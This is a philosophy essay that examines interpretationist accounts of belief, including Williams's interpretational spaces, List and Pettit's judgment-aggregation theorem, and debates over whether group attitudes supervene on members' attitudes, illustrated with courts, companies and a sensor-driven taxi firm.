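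Pautz can refute the one-to-one constraint with a single possible twin who has beliefs without the matching inner states. Surface supervenience is harder to establish, because he has to show that every possible twin with Sally's surface would share her beliefs, however that twin worked inside. Williams accepts the refutation but not surface supervenience, so he needs a definition on which inner organisation matters but can differ between thinkers.

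### A space of interpretations for each kind of thinker

Williams's main statement of his theory assigned contents to the word-like parts of thoughts, but he also meant the theory to cover thinkers whose thoughts have no such parts. Chalmers asked him how a more general version, which did not presuppose these parts, could take account of them.

Williams answered both critics by changing what the candidate interpretations are. An interpretational space is a range of candidates suited to a given kind of internal organisation. Every candidate specifies what a system believes and desires at each time, but candidates can do this in different ways:

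- A **stage-based** interpretation assigns beliefs and desires to the whole system at a time.
- A **state-based** interpretation assigns a type of attitude and a content to each inner state.
- A **compositional** interpretation assigns objects and properties to the word-like parts of inner states, with rules for working out the content of a whole state from its parts.

Let Sₓ be the finest-grained space that is relevant to creatures of x's kind. Williams calls this the space "tailored" for x. His repaired definitions are:

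- **Belief:** Necessarily, for any x, x believes that p if and only if J assigns x the belief that p, where J is the correct interpretation of x within Sₓ.
- **Correctness:** Necessarily, for any x, J is the correct interpretation of x within Sₓ if and only if J makes x more rational than any other interpretation in Sₓ does, given x's evidence and dispositions to act.

Suppose that Blanca thinks in inner sentences, while her friend Mona thinks with an inner map. Both know the way to the café.

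| | Blanca | Mona |
|---|---|---|
| What receives content | Inner words for the café, the station and being north of something | Marks on the map, and the directions and distances between them |
| Rule for the whole | The sentence is true if the café is north of the station | The map is accurate if things are arranged as their marks are |
| State that carries the belief | One sentence among many | The entire map |
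| Resulting belief | The café is north of the station | The café is north of the station |

Each space also contains bad interpretations. On one, Blanca's word for "north of" stands for being south of something. On another, the top of Mona's map represents the south. On either interpretation, the person ignored what she saw on earlier visits and is now deliberately walking away from where she thinks the coffee is. The correct interpretation in each space makes her more rational.

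Mona does not have a separate inner state for each belief. If the mark for the café moves, her beliefs about its distance from the station, the bakery and her own house change at once. Under the old constraint, she would not have counted as having these beliefs. On the new definitions, we interpret her map and then derive a stage-based interpretation, which specifies what she believes. For Blanca, we go from the contents of her inner words to the contents of her sentences, and use each sentence's role to determine whether it expresses a belief or a desire. We then add her implicit beliefs, which we might identify with dispositions to form explicit ones. Both methods give interpretations in the same stage-based space, so we can compare the two friends. Their beliefs may still differ. Blanca can believe that the café is north of the station without any belief about how far it is, whereas an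 ordinary map that shows both must also show how far apart they are.

Williams argues that this still excludes Blockhead. Its inner states are neither the same as Sally's nor isomorphic to them, so its tailored space does not overlap with hers. The most rationalising fine-grained interpretation of Sally therefore cannot also be the most rationalising interpretation of Blockhead, even though the two have the same dispositions.

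Two subjects can share beliefs even if their spaces of interpretations do not overlap, as the friends Blanca and Mona do. Williams therefore also has to show that no correct interpretation within Blockhead's own space gives it Sally's beliefs. Suppose that the finest relevant space for Blockhead simply assigns a set of beliefs and desires to each position in the tree. The most rationalising interpretation in that space would then give it all of Sally's beliefs. Williams could reply that positions in a tree are not suitable things to interpret, because they have no parts that recur in different situations and work together. But then he needs to say how much structure is enough, and whether Pautz's brainless twin has it. Block, who had the same difficulty, thought that his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and wished he could say more about what this richness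 was.

The example of the inner colour words also depends on which interpretations a space contains. If your space includes interpretations on which a word can change its content for ten seconds, one of those would make you more rational than an interpretation on which you are secretly wrong about tomatoes. But if contents could change that freely, the fact that the same words recur in many thoughts would hardly limit the possible interpretations.

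### Standards of rationality for other thinkers

Williams wanted his framework to cover octopuses, aliens, group agents and future general AI without assuming that any of them think in sentences. The new definitions allow for this, but they still depend on a standard of rationality. Williams says our theories of when beliefs and actions are justified are designed for human beings and often presuppose human psychology. For example, our ordinary ideas about deduction seem to presuppose that beliefs are structured like language. To make predictions about an alien's concepts, we would need to know how its mind was organised and what was rational for it, or have a theory of rationality without such presuppositions. He acknowledges that neither is readily available.

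If Blanca believes that the café is open and the bakery is closed, she should be willing to infer that the café is open. Mona has no such inference to make, because a map that shows both facts already shows each of them. We might instead judge her rationality by whether she changes her map when she sees that something has moved, or whether she has two maps that conflict. These sensible standards come from thinking about how maps work, and a theory of rational deduction would not supply them.

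Desires are even harder to judge. A basic craving for mud makes no sense in a human, but an earthworm has good reason to swallow soil, so an interpreter who applied human standards to it could reject the correct interpretation. Pautz suggests that our reasons for wanting things come partly from conscious experiences, as when Sally's pain gives her a reason to want it to stop. If he is right, we may have to know what an octopus feels before we can say what it would be rational for it to want. A company with no feelings of its own would need another source of reasons. And if nothing limits what such a system could reasonably want, we again can't rule out the trivial interpretation that it wants to do whatever it does.

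An unfamiliar psychology is not in itself a reason to deny that something thinks. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. If psychologists then discovered that Martian minds work very differently from ours, he says, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent. His own view avoids this because it excludes one kind of processing without requiring any particular kind. Williams needs more, since he has to say which interpretation makes a Martian most rational. Our own standards of rationality are probably a reasonable guide for creatures who behave so much like us, but they are much less reliable for an octopus.

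### Which space suits a system

The facts about a system's organisation are supposed to settle which space is tailored for it, so no interpreter has to choose one. But a tailored space is defined in terms of the finest relevant grain and the system's kind, and neither is always clear.

We can describe a brain as billions of neurons, as a set of interacting regions or perhaps as a store of inner sentences. The neuron-level description is the most detailed, but it is presumably not the relevant one, because single neurons do not seem to work like words. If the relevant parts are the ones that have content, we have to know something about content before we can choose a space, but the choice of space is supposed to help determine content. Williams could avoid this circle by looking for parts that recur in many states and make the same causal contribution each time. Psychologists would have to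 find these parts, and Lewis did not want the analysis of belief to depend on such findings. In a letter that Elliott quotes, Lewis says that common-sense psychology is no good guide to how a belief system splits into smaller states.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis allows for indeterminacy in Karl's beliefs and desires when the choice of kind is unclear. The same seems to follow for interpretational spaces. Suppose that one good description of a system reveals sentence-like parts and another reveals map-like parts, and that the best interpretation in one space attributes the belief that p while the best in the other does not. Unless something favours one description, there may be no fact about whether the system believes that p. Such indeterminacy is probably rare for human beings, who are similar inside and belong to an obvious kind. It could be more common for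 a company with an unusual organisation, or for a computer program of a new design.

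## Why a collective's attitudes can differ from its members' attitudes

Even a case with only three people and two questions raises a problem for the idea that a company believes whatever most of its members believe. The idea is appealing because a company has no brain to examine, but we can ask its members what they believe. It would also make corporate attitudes as easy to explain as aggregate ones.

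### The voting case

Three judges, Ana, Ben and Cleo, have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and he did something that a contract of that kind forbids (q). List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, take the example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. The judges vote like this:

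| | p | q | p and q (liable) | not (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | no | yes |
| Cleo | no | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant did what the contract forbids, and that he is not liable. This happens because Ana and Ben are the majority for p, Ana and Cleo are the majority for q, and only Ana belongs to both.

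The votes can take place months apart. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to spend less on everything else. A majority may well vote against this, although earlier majorities have committed the party to policies that it cannot otherwise afford.

List and Pettit are concerned with yes-or-no judgments, not credences. If we averaged the judges' credences, treating each yes as 1 and each no as 0, the court would have a credence of 2/3 in p, 2/3 in q and 1/3 in both together. These credences are coherent. But a court has to reach a verdict, and if it accepts whatever it considers more likely than not, it will again accept p and accept q but reject their conjunction, which is inconsistent.

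### The impossibility result

One might hope that a better voting rule would solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule of a very general kind can. They consider groups of two or more people who vote on at least p, q, "p and q" and its negation. They require each member's set of judgments, and the group's, to be:

- **complete:** for every proposition under discussion, it includes either the proposition or its negation;
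- **consistent:** it never includes both;
- **deductively closed:** it includes every proposition under discussion that follows from the others it includes.

The rule that turns the members' judgments into the group's must also meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and closed sets of judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which set.
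- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no rule satisfies all of these conditions. The example of the judges shows why. Given anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it. Since p, q and "not (p and q)" have two supporters each, the court must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, closure requires it to accept "p and q" as well, which contradicts "not (p and q)". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because it has not accepted "not (p and q)". Closure then requires it to accept p, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of the three.

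The same argument works for any larger odd number of members. We can add the extra members in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both, and the three totals remain equal. In a group with an even number of members, half may accept "p and q" and half its negation, so the group must accept both propositions or neither.

List and Pettit explain how real groups manage to hold consistent views. Members can discuss a question until their views line up, which amounts to giving up universal domain. Majority voting keeps the group's views consistent if an odd number of members can be arranged in a row so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The group then always agrees with the member in the middle. Ana, Ben and Cleo cannot be arranged this way. If Cleo came to reject both p and q, however, they could stand in alphabetical order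 and the court would share Ben's views.

A group can also give up anonymity by letting one person decide, or give up completeness by requiring more than a bare majority. With three questions, requiring more than two thirds of the votes guarantees consistency. For three judges that means unanimity, and this court would reach no view on any of the three questions.

### A view that the members reject

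The remaining option is to give up systematicity, which List and Pettit consider the most controversial of the conditions. In a premise-based procedure, members vote only on certain propositions, the premises, and the group accepts whatever follows from the results. If our court votes on p and on q, it finds the defendant liable, although Ben and Cleo both think he is not liable.

A collective can even decide to do something that all its members oppose. Suppose three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do so if, and only if, the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. One doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the guard would work, and the third cannot afford the loss. Each accepts the other two premises. If they vote on the premises separately,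 every premise passes by two votes to one, so the company decides to give up the pay rise, although all three workers oppose doing so.

A group doesn't have to use this procedure. It could vote only on the conclusion, and people may disagree about which propositions should count as premises. But a group that has to give reasons for what it does, as courts and promotion committees do, has a strong motive to let its reasons settle its conclusions. If the company then buys the guard and cites the danger when asked why, it would be odd to say that it believes the purchase was a mistake.

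A group's view on a proposition depends on its members' whole sets of judgments, so we cannot work it out from their views on that proposition alone. Imagine another court, in which one judge accepts both p and q and the other two reject both. The judges vote on liability as before, one for and two against, but a premise-based procedure now clears the defendant because p and q get only one vote each. List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, accordingly hold that a group's judgments can differ from its members' judgments on the same matter, and that this does not make group agency mysterious.

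In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit draw the stronger conclusion that the dependence is so complicated that facts about a group are not readily reducible to facts about individuals, and that nobody could predict the group's attitudes from facts about its members. *How to be a redundant realist* (2012) rejects this inference as invalid. The voting case does not support it, since anyone who knows the procedure and how each judge votes on p and q can predict the verdict every time. Predicting a multinational company's attitudes this way may be hopeless, but only because of the company's scale.

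### The supervenience thesis

In the same book, List and Pettit claim that a group agent's attitudes and actions supervene on its members' contributions. So if two groups differ in what they believe or do, their members must differ in what they contribute. As Brouwer and colleagues point out, List and Pettit allow in principle that members contribute actions as well as attitudes, but try to account for the group's attitudes and actions using only the members' attitudes.

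The philosopher Brian Epstein calls the narrower claim that members' attitudes completely determine a group's attitudes "Members Only". He says nearly everyone who writes about the subject assumes it, including Gilbert as well as List and Pettit. The claim is compatible with wide content. What Pierre believes may depend on which city he has heard of, but his group's attitudes could still depend only on what he and the other members believe.

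Suppose two courts have judges with exactly the same opinions about the defendant, but one court votes on each premise and the other votes directly on liability. The courts can reach opposite verdicts, and the difference seems to come from how the courts are organised, not from their members.

List and Pettit reply that organisation is not a further factor, because it shows up in what members do and are disposed to do. In their example, a democratic group and a dictatorial one have members with the same opinions, but only the members of the democratic group are disposed to count votes and act on the result. Likewise, the judges in our two courts are disposed to do different things with the same ballot papers. This is a good reply to the objection as it stands. To refute the thesis, we need two situations in which the members have the same attitudes and dispositions but the group's attitudes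 still differ.

### Weighted votes and a gavel

Epstein describes a group of shareholders whose votes count in proportion to the shares they own. Suppose Dora has 60 of a firm's 100 shares, Emil has 25 and Farah has 15. If Dora wants to sell a factory and the others want to keep it, the firm decides to sell. If Dora had 40 shares, Emil 35 and Farah 25, the firm would decide to keep the factory, even though none of them had changed their minds.

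A defender of the thesis can again appeal to dispositions. The shareholders are disposed to treat Dora's vote as decisive when she has 60 shares, but not when she has 40. Brouwer and colleagues accept that this reply can rescue the thesis if we count dispositions among the members' contributions.

But the reply seems to work only if the shareholders know who owns what. Suppose they are disposed to weight votes by the share register, but none of them has looked at it recently. They have this disposition whether the register lists Dora as owning 60 shares or 40, so it cannot explain the difference between selling and keeping. The defender could then say that owning 60 shares is a fact about Dora, and in that sense part of what she contributes. This is reasonable, since she is a member. But her contribution then includes a legal position, which depends on contracts and records as well as on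 what she thinks or would do.

Epstein's other case is the board of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which can set subway fares only while it is in session. It is in session only once the parliamentarian, an official who is not a member of the board, has opened the meeting with a gavel. Suppose all the members agree that fares should go up. If the parliamentarian has used the gavel, the board has decided to raise fares. Otherwise it has decided nothing, and the members may not even know which is the case.

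The members' dispositions don't account for the difference, because in both situations they are disposed to treat their agreement as a decision if the meeting is in session. A defender of the thesis might say that the board wants higher fares in both situations, and that the gavel only gives its wish legal force. That may be right about the wish, but the thesis also covers a group's actions, and the board decides on a fare in only one of the situations.

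One could also say that the gavel matters only because people accept the rule that gives it its power. Epstein calls the facts that set up such a rule anchors, and the facts that meet its conditions on a given occasion grounds. Gallotti, in *Collective Attitudes and the Anthropocentric View*, explains the distinction using money. A piece of paper is a dollar bill only if the right institution issued it. That it was issued this way is a ground, while the attitudes that lead people to accept the rule are anchors. People's acceptance of the rule about the gavel may likewise explain why the gavel counts, but it doesn't determine whether the parliamentarian used it this morning.

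So the defender probably has to say that the parliamentarian belongs to the board after all. Brouwer and colleagues object that an organisation can normally stipulate who its members are, and on this proposal the MBTA could not. The defender could reply that the parliamentarian belongs to a slightly larger collective agent and not to the official institution, but that separates the institution from the agent, when part of the aim was to understand how institutions can be agents.

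If anyone who makes a difference to a group's attitudes is automatically a member, the thesis also becomes true partly by definition, because no outsider could ever be a counterexample. We could no longer learn anything from it about groups whose membership we had settled in some other way. Cases like the parliamentarian's are not unusual. For example, the coach, rather than the players, appoints a football team's captain.

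### The law firm and the electricity company

In the MBTA case, the members supply the opinion and the outsider only makes it official. Brouwer and colleagues describe a case in which the outsider supplies the opinion as well. A company retains a law firm to handle any legal trouble. When a claim arrives, the firm takes a position on the company's behalf, and this becomes the company's position. Philosophers call this proxy action. The law may be so complicated that nobody at the company could understand the position, and the company may not even record it.

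The company's managers hired the firm and are disposed to stand by what it does, but this disposition does not determine what the company's position is, even if a defender could say that the position comes from them. Suppose the firm could argue either that a contract was void or that it had expired. The company's position would depend on which argument the firm made, though the managers would be exactly the same in both cases.

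Counting the lawyers as members of the company would deal with this, but a law firm may have dozens of clients, some of them competitors, and its lawyers would then be members of every client company. Counting them as members would also erase the distinction between employees and outside help, which companies draw for good reasons.

A better reply is to deny that the company believes what its lawyers argue. If Blanca's lawyer offers a technical defence that she cannot follow, we do not normally conclude that she believes it, and there is no obvious reason to treat a company differently. The case is therefore a weak example of belief, but it is a stronger example of action. Blanca has contested the claim, even though her lawyer did all the work, and so has the company. Since List and Pettit's thesis is also about actions, the case still counts against it.

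The electricity company is a better test for belief. It deals with its customers through an automated system that tracks what they use and owe. According to Brouwer and colleagues, anyone who wants to know what the company believes about a customer's balance should look at the state of this system, not at its employees' minds. Suppose the system records that a customer owes £84, and no employee has ever thought about it. If a glitch had made the system record £48 instead, the company would have believed something different, even though its employees would have been no different.

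Employees are disposed to rely on whatever the system shows, but this doesn't explain why the company believes the balance is £84 rather than £48, because they would rely on either figure just as readily. The defender could say that the company has no belief about the balance until somebody looks it up. But the system may send the bill and add a late fee before anyone does, and then we would have to say that the company charged £84 without any belief about what the customer owed.

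Counting the accounts system as a member is a bigger problem for the thesis than counting the parliamentarian was, because the parliamentarian at least has attitudes to contribute and an accounts system probably has none. If the system counts as a member, "the contributions of the members" just means the states of the company's parts, and the thesis no longer explains a group's attitudes in terms of individuals and their attitudes. The defender also couldn't fall back on the claim that people, inside or outside the company, settle what it believes, because the glitch changes the balance without changing anyone's attitudes.

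According to the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Avram Hiller and R. Wolfe Randall reached a similar conclusion about knowledge in 2022, arguing that what a group knows does not supervene on its members' mental states. This is less surprising than the same claim about belief, because only truths can be known, and so on most views even one person's knowledge depends on more than her state of mind.

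### Which facts a theory must be able to use

For some collectives, the members' attitudes may be all we need to work out the collective's attitudes. Brouwer and colleagues give the example of a bowling team of four that believes it can win a trophy. But a theory meant to cover courts and companies must be able to use the members' whole sets of judgments and the procedure that combines them. It must also be able to use legal facts (such as who owns which shares), the actions of people outside the collective, and the states of machines that have no attitudes of their own.

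This does not make corporate attitudes a basic feature of the world, since physical facts about gavels, registers and servers could still determine them. Nor does it make attitudes unimportant. Gallotti warns that even if social facts depend on more than people's minds, collective attitudes may still help explain them. But Brouwer and colleagues acknowledge that the more kinds of fact a theory draws on, the harder it is to explain simply how they add up to a belief or a desire.

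## How an ideal interpreter would interpret a collective

Brouwer and colleagues want a theory that takes into account gavels, share registers and billing systems as well as people's opinions. They take the method for interpreting one person, apply it to a collective, and ask what has to change. Ferrario (2017), in *Sociomaterial Agency Beyond Group Agency*, had already sketched such an account for collectives of people and machines, and proposed implementing it with theories of judgment aggregation, the field that includes List and Pettit's theorem.

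Brouwer and colleagues treat an interpretation as a theory of why a system does what it does, so they think we should rank interpretations much as scientists rank theories, for example by how simple they are and how much they unify. Unlike other theories, an interpretation should also make the system rational, because we want to explain an action by the agent's reasons for it, not by its physical causes. An interpretation on which the agent had no good reason fails to do that. By rationality they mean maximising expected utility and updating on evidence. They set aside the richer standard that Williams wants.

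They also say that representation theorems let the interpreter derive a unique set of credences and preferences from an agent's evidence and choices. Given Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma, this looks too optimistic even for a person, and it is no easier for a company. So several interpretations may remain even once we know a collective's evidence and actions, which we do not know at the start.

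An interpreter needs evidence in the form of propositions the agent can update on. If Karl stands in a field, the exact number of blades of grass is in some sense available to him, but he does not take it in, so it cannot help to explain what he does. Williams determines what a person takes in by looking at the functions of the perceptual system. Companies do not all share such a system.

### What counts as a collective's evidence

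We might try to find one type of state that serves as evidence in every collective, such as the members' beliefs, their perceptions, or a state of shared evidence defined in terms of both. Brouwer and colleagues test the simplest version, on which a collective has evidence that p if and only if one of its members believes that p. This version counts some beliefs that aren't part of the collective's evidence and leaves out some evidence that the collective has.

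Suppose Karl buys aeroplanes for an airline and has strong opinions about breakfast cereals. Except perhaps by a strange accident, these opinions never reach anyone at the airline who could act on them, so they are not part of the airline's evidence. Janine, the head of in-flight catering, may hold exactly the same opinions, but hers are part of the airline's evidence because they affect what it serves. Whether an employee's opinions count as the airline's evidence depends on how information moves through the company.

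The definition also leaves out some evidence. Suppose that Uber installs sensors around a city that go "ping" when it rains, so that the company can raise prices before demand increases. A sensor does not believe that it is raining, because a state is a belief partly because of how it interacts with desires, and a sensor has no desires. Yet the ping seems to be part of Uber's evidence.

One could reply that Uber has the evidence only when an employee notices the ping. Brouwer and colleagues think that if nobody noticed, we would say that Uber had failed to act on its evidence, not that it had none. They admit that this may not convince everyone. The case is stronger if software raises the price as soon as the sensor pings. Uber has then responded to the rain although no employee knew about it, but the rival view implies that it responded to no evidence.

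Replacing beliefs with perceptions does not help, since Karl also sees many things that the airline ignores. Brouwer and colleagues conclude that no single type of state counts as evidence for every collective. We can still generalise to some extent, because one court handles information in much the same way as another.

### What counts as a collective's action

A company can act through one person, a team, or everyone in it. One person at Starbucks may use their authority to invest in a new coffee machine. The Beverage Development Team may invent a new frappuccino. The whole company may vote to buy out its shareholders and become a workers' cooperative. All three are equally actions of Starbucks.

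But if a barista buys a coffee machine for her own kitchen, Starbucks has not bought one. Requiring more people to take part does not solve the problem. If all the staff of a small café play in the same football team and win a match, the café has not won it. Theories of joint action explain how several people's intentions fit together, but not whether the result is an action of the café, the team or neither.

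The people have to act on behalf of the collective. According to Brouwer and colleagues, an action is the collective's if it results from one of the collective's intentions. An intention is a state that results from choosing among options based on beliefs, desires and evidence, and that normally brings about the chosen option. A collective's intention can be an official's decision, a joint intention of several members, or a manager's decision that other people carry out.

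A machine can also play this role. Suppose a passenger sets off an alarm at an airport and an automatic door closes in front of him. The door has no mental states, but closing it is how airport security stops the passenger, so Brouwer and colleagues count this as an intentional action of airport security. They accept that there may be no separate state that is the intention to close the door, because the same is often true when a person does something both intentionally and automatically.

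This account of "on behalf of" uses the collective's intentions, which it explains in terms of the collective's beliefs and desires. But the interpreter is still trying to find those beliefs and desires, so we cannot first list the collective's actions and then look for attitudes that make sense of them.

### Choosing structure and attitudes together

People's senses and muscles work in broadly the same way, so we can suppose that an interpreter of people already knows what counts as evidence and action for them. But collectives vary as widely as the ways people can organise themselves, so Brouwer and colleagues require the interpreter to find out a collective's structure too. A structure is a function σ from the physical states in and around the collective to a set of evidence Eσ and a set of intentions Iσ.

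An organisation chart is not a structure in this sense. It describes who does what and who reports to whom, which may help to explain how a company manages to act as an agent. The function σ instead specifies which physical states amount to evidence and intentions. Brouwer and colleagues also speak of cognitive structure, meaning the way in which evidence, beliefs, desires and intentions affect one another. The interpreter looks for a σ that gives the collective a rational cognitive structure. The procedure has five steps:

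1. Gather everything that might matter, including what the members think and do, the information in machines, and anything outside the collective that affects it or that it affects.
2. Consider the candidate structures. Each yields its own Eσ and Iσ.
3. Under each structure, find the credences C and utilities U that make the intentions most rational given the evidence.
4. Compare the best interpretations under the different structures, and choose the structure whose best interpretation makes the collective most rational.
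5. Ascribe to the collective the beliefs and desires in that interpretation.

The order is only for presentation. The interpreter solves for σ, C and U at the same time, much as Lewis allowed an interpreter to try every combination of Karl's attitudes and the meanings of his sentences.

Suppose Karl knows that the brand of cereal served on the airline's planes is awful. The procedure correctly excludes his opinion from the airline's evidence. If his opinion were included, the airline would be irrational, because it would keep serving a cereal that it had strong reason to drop. A structure that excludes his opinion avoids this irrationality, so the interpreter prefers it.

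Step 4 applies only if other things are equal, and a good deal depends on what that qualification covers. *Hybrid collective intentionality (extended abstract)* (Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello, 2024) repeats the qualification in its summary of the theory.

### A taxi firm in the rain

Suppose a taxi firm sets its prices once each evening. Over 20 evenings, ten rainy and ten dry, it raises them on nine of the rainy evenings and one of the dry ones. A sensor on the depot roof detects rain correctly every time and sends a signal to the pricing software. The managers work in another city. None of them knows the weather at the depot, and none of their other beliefs varies with that weather or with the prices.

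Suppose the firm cares only about money, so that we can measure utility in pounds:

| | Rainy evening | Dry evening |
|---|---|---|
| Raise prices | £1,200 | £500 |
| Keep normal prices | £900 | £700 |

On one possible structure, the managers' beliefs are the firm's only evidence, so its evidence is the same every evening. If the firm's credence in rain is always 0.5, raising prices is worth £850 and keeping them normal is worth £800, so it should always raise them, but it did so on only ten evenings. With different utilities, never raising prices might be best, but that also fits only ten evenings, so no policy of setting the same price every evening can fit more than ten.

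The second structure includes the sensor and gives the firm a credence in rain of 0.95 after a signal and 0.05 without one. After a signal, raising prices is worth 0.95 × 1,200 + 0.05 × 500 = £1,165, and keeping them normal is worth £890. Without a signal, the figures are £535 and £710. So the firm should raise prices exactly when it gets a signal, and 18 of its 20 choices fit this policy. By the standard in step 4, the second structure is better than the first, although no manager has ever had the belief it attributes to the firm.

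One objection to this result, which the author raises, is that the interpreter could say the firm does not care what it charges. Raising prices and keeping them normal would then be equally good every evening, so all 20 choices would be rational, even if the managers' beliefs were the only evidence.

Brouwer and colleagues can reply that this does not explain why the increases nearly all happened in the rain. If the firm's indifference made each price as random as a coin toss, the probability of this exact record would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If the firm follows the signal but makes a mistake one time in ten, the probability is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0015, almost 1,600 times higher. This is a good reply, but it relies on how well an interpretation predicts what happens, not only on how rational it makes the firm.

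### Fixing and grounding

The signals and the price changes together fix the firm's belief, in that they determine which attitude to assign, but they do not constitute it. A value in the software's memory probably grounds the belief. The signals change this value, which then affects the price.

Brouwer and colleagues find the same two relations in Karl. His perceptions and actions fix his beliefs and desires, but his physical states, such as brain states, ground all of these. His perceptions cause beliefs, and his beliefs and desires cause him to act. Because the ideal interpreter also knows the physical facts, she can work out which attitudes Karl has and then look for the states that play the corresponding causal roles.

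We can divide the claim that a group's attitudes depend only on its members' attitudes into two: that the members' attitudes alone fix the group's attitudes, and that they alone ground them. Brouwer and colleagues reject both claims.

- **Fixing:** When a law firm contests a claim for a company, the lawyers' decisions are among the company's actions. An interpreter who considered only the members would leave out behaviour that the company's beliefs and desires have to explain.
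- **Grounding:** The states of an electricity company's accounts system, and not anything in its employees' brains, constitute its beliefs about what its customers owe.

The distinction also helps with the doubt about whether a company believes what its lawyers argue. The interpreter has to explain why the company contests the claim, but she does not have to attribute the lawyers' theory of the contract to the company. A desire not to pay, together with a belief that its lawyers know how to avoid paying, would explain it. The lawyers' action can therefore help determine what the company wants even if the company has no view on the law.

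The claim about members fails in both ways in the taxi firm. The signals that help to fix the belief are not anyone's attitudes, and the value in the software's memory that grounds the belief is not anyone's attitude either.

### Making every choice rational

The author also uses the taxi firm to raise a more serious objection. If the interpreter can choose what counts as evidence, she can make almost anything rational. Suppose a structure counts each increase in price as evidence of rain. Then the firm had no evidence of rain on the rainy evening when it kept its prices down, so keeping them down was reasonable. It had misleading evidence of rain on the dry evening when it raised them, so raising them was reasonable too. This structure fits all 20 choices, two more than the structure that includes the sensor, so it wins.

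This resembles the interpretation on which Blanca wants to do exactly what she does. But a limit on reasonable desires does not help here, because the taxi firm still has an ordinary desire for money, and we have instead adjusted the evidence to suit its behaviour.

Simplicity excludes the version of this trick in which a structure lists the evenings on which the firm had evidence of rain, because the list must be as long as the record it is supposed to explain. But the rule "an increase in price is evidence of rain" is short and does not mention the sensor.

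A better reply appeals to causes. For Brouwer and colleagues, perceptions must register states of the outside world and influence beliefs, which then help to produce intentions. A price increase cannot help cause itself, so it cannot be the evidence that led to the increase. But before each increase, the software sends the booking system a command to raise the price. This command causes the increase, and it also occurs on most rainy evenings and few dry ones. If we count the command as evidence of rain, all 20 choices fit again.

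Asking what the firm would have done in other circumstances does not settle the matter either, if we look only at prices. If someone had poured water on the sensor on a dry evening, the software would have sent the command and the price would have gone up. On one structure the sensor misled the firm, and on the other the command did. The price follows the command in every case we imagine, so further cases of this kind only add to those that the trivial structure fits.

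It helps to consider several actions at once. Suppose the signal also makes another program call in extra drivers, and did so on the rainy evening when prices stayed down. If the command is the evidence, the firm called in drivers for rain it had no reason to expect. We could also count the call to the drivers as evidence of rain, but then the firm would have conflicting evidence from its price software and its driver software about the same evening. If the sensor provides the evidence, we need only one piece of evidence and one mistake about prices.

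We can also change what the firm wants. If the managers set the software to attract new customers rather than to earn as much as possible, the signals would still arrive on rainy evenings, but the commands to raise prices would stop. Because the commands depend so heavily on the firm's goals, they are poor candidates for evidence about the weather.

So simplicity and counterfactual tests can together exclude the trivial structure if the firm does enough different things. If it only ever changed one price and its goals never varied, there might be no fact about whether it misread the weather or chose the wrong price. That indeterminacy seems tolerable in such a simple system. But these tests check whether a state behaves like evidence, not how rational the firm is, so an interpreter who aimed only to maximise the firm's rationality would have no reason to use them.

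The interpreter could instead manipulate the list of actions. She could say that the two prices that don't fit were malfunctions, not actions, and all 18 remaining choices would then fit. This is sometimes correct, since a software crash is more like a muscle spasm than a decision. But she needs independent evidence of a crash. If failing to fit were enough to make something a malfunction, no collective could ever act unreasonably.

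### Doing without an independent first layer

Williams avoids some of these problems because he settles what Blanca perceives and intends before considering how rational she is. Pautz explains in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams* that Williams proceeds in this order because defining belief in terms of evidence and action would be circular if the definition used beliefs to specify the evidence and actions. Williams therefore uses functions to specify them.

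Brouwer and colleagues give up this independent first layer for collectives. This does not make their procedure circular, because one can solve for several unknowns at once, as in simultaneous equations. If Elliott is right that Lewis had no separate first stage either, Brouwer and colleagues are closer to Lewis's considered view on this point than Williams is.

The author thinks that letting the interpreter choose a collective's evidence has a drawback, because it favours bad evidence over bad reasoning as the explanation for poor choices. Suppose Blanca wants coffee and walks straight past an open café. Either she saw that it was open and acted unreasonably, or she did not see that it was open. Williams can decide between these by considering the state of her visual system. An interpreter free to choose the evidence that made Blanca most rational would always say that she had not seen that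 the café was open. Given the same freedom with the taxi firm, the interpreter attributes two poor choices to two pieces of misleading evidence.

It also allows an interpreter to reverse what the evidence means. Suppose we treat the signal as evidence of dry weather, and say that the firm likes to charge more when it is dry. As before, 18 of 20 choices fit. Chalmers points out that interpretationists have often dealt with such permutations by taking the content of some states for granted. We can't do that here if we also use rationality to determine the content of a collective's evidence. The firm's new desire might be unreasonable by a richer standard, but only if we can say what a taxi firm has reason to want.

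One remedy is to restore the first layer. According to Williams, parts of a system have functions because their properties help to explain what the whole system can do. A thermostat meets this condition, so eyes and evolution are not essential. The taxi firm can charge more when demand is high partly because the sensor responds to rain, so responding to rain is the sensor's function. The command's function is to change prices, so it is not evidence of rain. This remedy would also allow for the variety that Brouwer and colleagues emphasise, since a sensor in one firm and a receptionist in another can have the same function.

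But a firm has many capacities, including the capacity to annoy its customers, and we need to know which ones matter before we can say what its parts are for. The founders' purposes might settle this, or perhaps the practices that have kept the firm in business. If the founders' purposes settle it, people's attitudes help determine what counts as the firm's evidence, even when nobody at the firm has that evidence in mind.

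### Comparing different structures

In step 4, the interpreter compares interpretations that rest on different evidence and different actions. Brouwer and colleagues think this is probably possible but say it is hard to defend without a more exact description of the interpreter's choice.

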